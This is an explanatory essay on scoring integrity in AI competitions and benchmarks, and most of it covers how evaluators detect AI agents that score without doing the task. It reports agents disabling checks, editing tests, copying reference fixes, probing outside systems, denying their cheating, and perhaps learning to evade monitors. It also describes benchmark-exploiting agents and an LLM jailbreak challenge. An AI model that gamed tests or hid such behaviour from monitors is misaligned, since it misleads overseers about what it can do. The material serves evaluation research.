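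A program should sometimes decline a difficult case, for example so that a doctor can look at it. The rules should then specify the score for declining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and no answer earns 0. Answering raises the expected score only if the program's chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With c = 3, that threshold is 75%. The organisers should still divide the total by the number of test items, including unanswered ones, and publish the share that each entrant answered.

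### Repeating one entry, and changing the rules to stop it

When a competition asks entrants to produce items instead of answering them, an entrant can submit the same good item many times. Any score that adds up credit for each item rewards this. An average doesn't reward copies, but it discourages an entrant from adding a second good item that is slightly weaker than the first. Organisers can avoid both problems by merging copies before adding up credit.

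Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, ran into this problem with its African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge. Entrants looked for attacks in African languages, meaning prompts that make a language model behave unsafely, and submitted files containing their prompts and the models' responses. The competition ran from 20 March to 19 April 2026.

Four days after a Zindi competition began, *Scoring Update* (meganomaly, 2026) announced that duplicated attacks would no longer raise scores. It also required stronger evidence of safety failures and added a score for how believable and reproducible the results were. Zindi re-scored all earlier submissions and raised the submission limit after an entrant asked about it.

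In the discussion below the announcement, one entrant reported that a made-up model response had passed the checks. Another, Koleshjr, proposed that Zindi run every prompt on its own servers, since entrants could write whatever response they liked. The new rules also affected honest entrants. Some complained that the evaluator penalised grammar, formatting and special characters, and one said that working attacks had scored zero.

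The final procedure addressed some of these complaints. According to *Final Scores Are Live 🙌 Congrats to the winners!* (meganomaly, 2026), Zindi used language models to find copies and close variants, then tested whether the attacks worked again under controlled settings. Quality made up 55% of the final score, diversity 20%, reproducibility 15% and effort 10%. The system automatically chose one submission per participant or team for the final ranking.

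Entrants submitted 42,329 attacks, and the search for duplicates removed thousands of them. Zindi kept 4,216 for a public benchmark, but it also removed invalid and unreliable attacks, so repetition doesn't explain the whole reduction. The announcements don't give scores from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much repetition affected the ranking. If "effort" depends on the number of attacks, the final formula may still partly reward volume.

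Two people can also have the same idea independently, so Zindi credited both on the leaderboard but removed the duplicates from the benchmark. This makes sense because the leaderboard is meant to reward people's work, while the benchmark needs distinct items.

The best argument against changing the scoring after a competition starts is that organisers who can change the rules can also choose the winner. Reinke and colleagues calculated 12 plausible rankings for each of 45 medical-image tasks, using three metrics and different ways of combining the results. In 93% of the tasks, at least one of these choices changed the winner. Even when they kept the Dice coefficient fixed and changed only how the results were combined, the winner stayed the same in just 67% of the tasks. They recommend publishing the whole design before the competition, making any changes transparent, and excluding the organisers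 and their institutes from awards.

Keeping a rule that rewards copying would have been unfair to everyone who looked for new attacks. The March change came early and applied to everybody, and entrants had almost four weeks and extra submissions to adapt, so I think the rule on duplicates was justified. The other changes are harder to defend as fixes, because stricter evidence requirements and a new component can change the ranking of entries that contain no copies.

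The later changes raise a more serious problem. On 13 April, meganomaly (2026) told entrants in *Feedback on Final Evaluation* that their two best submissions would count and that humans would do the final evaluation. The final announcement, made after the competition had closed, instead describes one submission per entrant and three language models as quality judges, one of them a tie-breaker. An entrant who had divided good attacks between two submissions could have lost credit.

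A competition can reduce these disputes by stating in its original rules that it may merge duplicate entries. If it still has to change the scoring, it can publish the rankings under both the old and new rules. If the change only removes the reward for copying, entries without duplicates should keep their relative order. If their order changes, the organisers have also changed what they are measuring and should explain why.

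### Tuning to an automatic metric

Some entrants submit one honest attempt at every item but still exploit the scoring by training a system to do well on the metric itself. The 2025 machine-translation competition WMT25 shows how far metric scores can then diverge from human judgement. Its organisers had 60 systems to evaluate, too many for people to judge in every language.

The organisers therefore used two stages. The first is an automatic score called AutoRank, described in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). For most languages, AutoRank combines five metrics: two language-model judges, two trained metrics that compare a translation with a human one, and a trained metric that uses only the source text and the translation. The organisers put the metrics on a common scale, average them, and rescale the result so that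 the best system scores 1 and the worst gets a score equal to the number of systems.

The shortlist for each language pair began with the eight best "constrained" systems, which have at most 20 billion parameters and use only public data and models. The organisers then added the best remaining systems until they usually had 18. In the second stage, people marked errors in the translations, and for most language pairs they also gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. These judgements determined the shortlist's final ranking, and the other systems kept their automatic rank.

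The results are in Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small constrained system, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the human judges, who placed it in the top group for 14 pairs. Here are some of the results for translation from English:

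| Into | Shy, AutoRank | Shy, human score | Gemini, AutoRank | Gemini, human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 94.9 |

(Lower is better for AutoRank, and higher is better for the human score.)

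Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy did so well in AutoRank, the automatic ranking, because its developers had trained it using two metrics similar to those in AutoRank. One was a larger version of an AutoRank metric, and the other used the same judging method as an AutoRank metric but with a different language model. Several other systems also ranked lower with the human judges than in AutoRank, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations.

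The automatic ranking exaggerated Shy's lead, but Shy was still a good system. By average human score, it was among the top five machine systems for 13 of the 16 language pairs, and first for Korean. It was also the best constrained system for 10 pairs. Training on a metric can improve translations as well as inflate their scores, and the comparison with human judgement can't fully separate the two effects.

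The most extreme result probably has another cause. Human judges gave the four systems with the best AutoRank in Egyptian Arabic scores below 4 out of 100, while they gave GPT-4.1, with an AutoRank of 6.7, a score of 77. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. Some automatic metrics would probably miss this error, so a system can benefit from that weakness without training on the metrics.

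The training explanation doesn't fit Maasai well either. For Maasai and Bhojpuri, AutoRank used only chrF++, a simple measure of overlap with a human translation. Shy still came first on chrF++ in Maasai, but human judges gave it 4.8, compared with 9.8 for Gemini. Even the human translation scored only 9.6, so these scores are weak evidence of which system is useful.

The human ranking in the second stage limits the reward for tuning to the metrics, but the first stage can still exclude a good system. In Egyptian Arabic, Command A was the last system to qualify on overall AutoRank, with a preliminary value of 8.3. The human judges gave it 74.0, the second-highest score of any machine system. The next system, AyaExpanse-32B, had a value of 8.4 and got no human evaluation, so it is unknown how the judges would have scored it. Organisers could add a few randomly chosen systems to the shortlist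 to estimate how many good ones the automatic stage excludes.

Human judgement also needs checking. When annotators scored the same translations into Chinese, the correlation between their scores was only 0.23. In Serbian, annotators appear to have penalised some passages heavily just for using the Latin alphabet, with scores ranging from 10 to 90. Entrants can't easily train against annotators they have never met, but a ranking based on inconsistent scores can still be wrong.

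### Checking the winners

Organisers can check the leading entries more thoroughly than they could check every submission. Reinke and colleagues recommend that organisers ask entrants for their source code, and consider having them submit a program without ever receiving the test data. By running the program on every test item, organisers can find missing results and prevent entrants from correcting the output by hand. If organisers have to release the test items, they can mix in extra ones that don't count towards the score, so that correcting the output by hand takes more work.

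Before the deadline, organisers who plan to rerun entries should publish the software version, numerical precision and temperature they will use, because these settings can change a language model's output. One entrant in the Zindi competition asked Zindi for these details. Organisers should also publish how large a difference in results they will accept. They also have to test the right version of the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* warns that Arena did not guarantee that the ranked version was the one available to the public, and cites press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick.

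Detecting a lucky choice among many versions takes new data, because running the same code on the same items reproduces the lucky score. Suppose an entrant tests 27 systems on 1,000 items, and each system has a true accuracy of 80% and makes independent mistakes. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, so the highest score will be about 82.5% on average. On 1,000 new items, the system that got that score should average 80%.

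A drop of 2.5 points therefore doesn't prove cheating, and neither does losing first place. When Maier-Hein and colleagues resampled the test images of the 2015 competitions, the winner by the Dice coefficient was stable in only 21% of the tasks. Organisers should test several leading entries on the new data, along with an untuned baseline to show whether the new items are harder. If one entrant's score falls much more than the others', they have reason to examine that entry, though its system may just perform poorly on the new data.

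New test items don't expose a system trained to exploit the metric if the organisers score them with the same metric. The organisers need human judges or a metric that works differently to detect such a system. They should announce in advance whether this check can change the winner.

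## How do benchmarks catch AI agents that score without doing the task?

Because an AI agent can run programs, edit files and often search the internet, it can satisfy a scorer in ways that neither its developer nor the benchmark's designer intended. It may be able to change the conditions of its own test, whereas a classifier that relies on length can only use a pattern already in the texts.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past evaluations and found two ways that agents score without doing the task. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it exploits a difference between what the scorer checks and what the task is for. For example, one agent had to fix a bug that made a check in a program fail, but it disabled the check instead.

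NIST calls both kinds cheating, even if no written rule forbade the action. CAISI's *Background* explains that a measurement fails when the agent's solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the agent understood. "Cheating" therefore doesn't imply that a model meant to deceive anyone.

Evaluators can detect cheating in three main ways. They can run an agent that does nothing or one built to attack the scorer, set tasks that no honest agent can pass, or review the records of ordinary runs.

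### Null agents and exploiting agents

A null submission, in which the agent does nothing, takes almost no compute to run and should fail every task that requires action. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that such an agent could pass tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

Suppose a null agent passes 10 of 100 tasks and a real agent passes 46. It is better to score the real agent on the other 90 tasks than to subtract 10 from 46, because the real agent may have failed some of the 10 tasks the null agent passed by doing something. Those 10 tasks may still be useful if the right response is to leave everything unchanged, but organisers should report them separately.

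Testing with a null agent can't reveal a scorer that accepts wrong answers. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a task in the web-browsing benchmark WebArena where an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and was marked correct, though the right answer was 63 minutes. It also reports severe problems in eight of ten popular agent benchmarks.

An exploiting agent deliberately searches for such weaknesses. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported the results of running one on eight benchmarks. It scored 100% on five, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

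In May, the team published *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. It analyzes how the benchmark is scored, looks for eight known kinds of flaw, and then builds and tests an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

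BenchJack scored above 90% on nine of ten benchmarks, which together contain 8,614 tasks, and found 219 flaws. Most flaws affected either a single task or a whole benchmark, and a few of the benchmark-wide flaws accounted for the high scores. The most common of these were failing to separate the agent from the scorer and relying on results that the agent could alter. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack got nearly all tasks marked as solved without fixing anything. OpenAI's earlier audit of that benchmark had found the opposite problem, tests that reject correct fixes.

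The exploit score on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software, was 73% in April and above 90% in the May paper. An exploiting agent's score is therefore a minimum estimate of how much of a benchmark can be gamed, because a better attack may score higher.

The repair experiments support this. After one round of patches, the original exploits almost stopped working. But when BenchJack ran a new attack on the patched benchmarks, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair three times on the four better-designed benchmarks, and the share fell below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

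A result of zero means only that this attacker found no more exploits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, served as both attacker and repairer, so it could miss the same exploits in both roles. A patch can also make the scorer reject legitimate solutions, so designers should rerun known correct solutions after each repair.

These scores measure how vulnerable a benchmark is, not how often models exploit it, because BenchJack was instructed to cheat and could study the benchmark beforehand. But models do sometimes exploit such flaws. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. About a quarter of its correct answers were copies of the official fixes, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

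### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Evaluators can measure how often a model cheats by giving it tasks that have no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks from two coding benchmarks by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the one-off version, a single test expects a wrong result. For example, one program must count the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions, and the changed test expects 3 instead of the correct count, 2. In the conflicting version, the original test stays and a second test requires a different result, so no consistent program can pass both.

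The agents have instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Every pass should then be a case of cheating:

cheating rate = impossible tasks passed / impossible tasks attempted

A language model wrote the changes, so Zhong and colleagues checked that the changed tasks were impossible. For the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they ran the original correct fix and an empty submission, and discarded any changed task that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They also dropped tasks whose original fix failed in their set-up, which left 349 tasks in each version.

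GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. These are the rates on the conflicting version:

| Conditions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Strict, with an option to stop and call a human | 9% | 12% | much smaller fall |

With 349 tasks, each rate in the first row has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the row doesn't establish which of the three models cheats most. The differences between rows are much larger for the two OpenAI models.

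Instructions mattered even more on the 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original problems. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is contradictory on an impossible task. That contradiction can't explain the whole effect, because both models still cheated more than 85% of the time under a prompt that omitted the request to pass the tests.

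Hiding the tests from agents brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their scores on the original tasks. It also worked well against cheating by Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Read-only access did not stop agents from writing code that recognises a particular test. Allowing several submissions raised the average score on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

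A cheating rate therefore describes a model under particular conditions, and it should be reported with the ordinary score, because an agent that does nothing has a cheating rate of 0%. The rate also counts only successful cheating, so it misses a weak model's failed attempts. This may partly explain why more capable models generally had higher rates, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

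Some passes may not be cheating. Zhong and colleagues did not check the LiveCodeBench changes in the same way, because they had no standard solutions to run. GPT-5 passed three of the 103 tasks (2.9%) in the one-off version. If 8.8% of those changes were also faulty, an agent could pass about nine of the tasks honestly, so GPT-5's three passes would not be evidence of cheating.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead places shortcuts, such as a chance to skip a verification step, inside ordinary multi-step tasks, and tests 13 models. An agent can then succeed honestly, which is closer to normal use. But a pass no longer proves cheating, so the evaluator has to check how the agent passed.

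### Reviewing the runs

CAISI did this for its old evaluations, using language models to search the records and people to confirm each successful case. The percentages are the shares of runs that succeeded by cheating:

| Benchmark | Task | Type of cheating | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve a security puzzle | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
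| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a specified software flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The SWE-bench figures represent seven runs out of about 2,490. Five of the seven came from o4-mini, which is 1% of that model's runs. In CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that repairing those tasks would remove much of the problem.

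SWE-bench Verified was thus almost completely exploitable, but models rarely exploited it successfully in CAISI's runs. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the percentages are minimums. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successes. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, but no guess was right.

Once reviewers have found the cheating, the evaluator has to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 40 succeed honestly, 30 succeed by cheating and 30 fail:

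| Treatment of cheating | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40/100 | 40% |
| Discard | 40/70 | 57% |
| Count as success | 70/100 | 70% |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success assumes that the agent could have solved them all. Discarding the runs also assumes that the agent would have succeeded on those tasks as often as on the rest. If agents cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve, discarding the runs makes them look too capable.

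### METR's three time horizons

This choice had an extreme effect when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. METR fits a curve of the form

P(success on a task of length t) = logistic(b × (log h − log t))

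where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are therefore extrapolated far beyond the longest task. Discarding the cheating also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

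METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It thinks GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models, but bases this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The standard method is the safest of the three if the purpose is to avoid crediting a model with work it didn't do. It is less suitable for ruling out a dangerous ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task. Closing the loophole and running the task again would serve both purposes better.

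### Missed cases and false accusations

All of these corrections depend on correct labels. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on their impossible tasks, where the researchers already knew which runs had passed by cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent wrote code that contradicted its instructions and called this "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

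False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 3% of honest ones. If 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, it will catch 12, miss 8 and wrongly flag about 29 honest runs, so most of its flags will be wrong. If 400 of the runs involve cheating, it will catch 240 and wrongly flag 18 honest runs, so 93% of its flags will be correct, but it will miss 160 cases.

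If the two error rates are known, the evaluator can estimate the true rate without identifying every case:

true cheating rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first example, the monitor flags 4.14% of the runs, and the formula gives (4.14 − 3)/(60 − 3), or 2%. The error rates must be measured on similar tasks, though, because a monitor tested only on LiveCodeBench would seem far more reliable than it is on SWE-bench.

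CAISI tried to reduce both kinds of error. It had three language models review each run and rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and it counted a case if the average was at least 5 (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). The reviewers wrongly flagged unusual but legitimate solutions until CAISI gave them the intended solution for comparison.

Unclear rules also cause false accusations of cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its old Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up walkthroughs. The CVE-Bench instructions prohibited any additional information about the software flaw, though CAISI considered it legitimate to download the program's source code, so a model that followed the rule literally was at a disadvantage. CAISI rewrote the instructions, which also reduced false alarms.

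Other detection methods also have gaps. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a language-model judge, hidden tests and a check for edited test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Asking a model whether it cheated is less reliable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, all five attempted to cheat, but they did not consistently admit it when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with manual review, and treats the cheating rates it measures as minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the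 rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%.

One of AISI's tasks was impossible by accident. The model kept trying to cheat, and even tried to reach AISI's own systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. This caused no damage, but designers who set impossible tasks on purpose need a secure test environment.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covers ten categories of task and plants a ready-made answer in each scenario. In September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 48.2%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gave later results, in which Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11%.

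Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a separate tracker in December. The models with the lowest rates of reward hacking on the tracker were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures below for individual models come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | CheatBench, September | CheatBench, later | Gray Swan, December |
|---|---|---|---|
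| Astra (OpenAI) | 48.2% | – | 0.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | – | 11% | 4.1% |
| Grok (xAI) | 81.5% (4.6) | 78% | 50.9% (4.7) |
| Gemini (Google) | – | 75% | 62.8% (3.8 Flash) |

Both the model version and the test changed in Astra's row, so the fall doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the problem. Gray Swan's announcement also lists GPT-6 Astra among the models with rates of at most 9.5%. If CheatBench tested that version, much of the difference comes from the tests. Within CheatBench, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of the knowledge-work tasks, so an overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

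CheatBench also doesn't expressly forbid using the planted answer, so its rates partly measure whether a model infers an unstated rule, whereas ImpossibleBench states the rule. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour.

Gray Swan's test has only 25 scenarios. A rate of 0.8% implies that each was run many times, but repeated runs don't show how a model would behave in a new scenario. The company also works for the laboratories it ranks, and Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* notes that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Google DeepMind and xAI are also clients, so being a client doesn't by itself explain the ranking.

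A low rate of detected cheating can also mean that a model hides its cheating better. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR would worry more if obvious cheating became much rarer in later models, because training might have taught them to avoid detection. Mazeika raises the same concern about models that learn during training that they are being monitored. Impossible tasks are a partial check, because a pass exposes cheating even if the monitor misses it. However, a model that recognises the test may behave honestly there and still cheat elsewhere.
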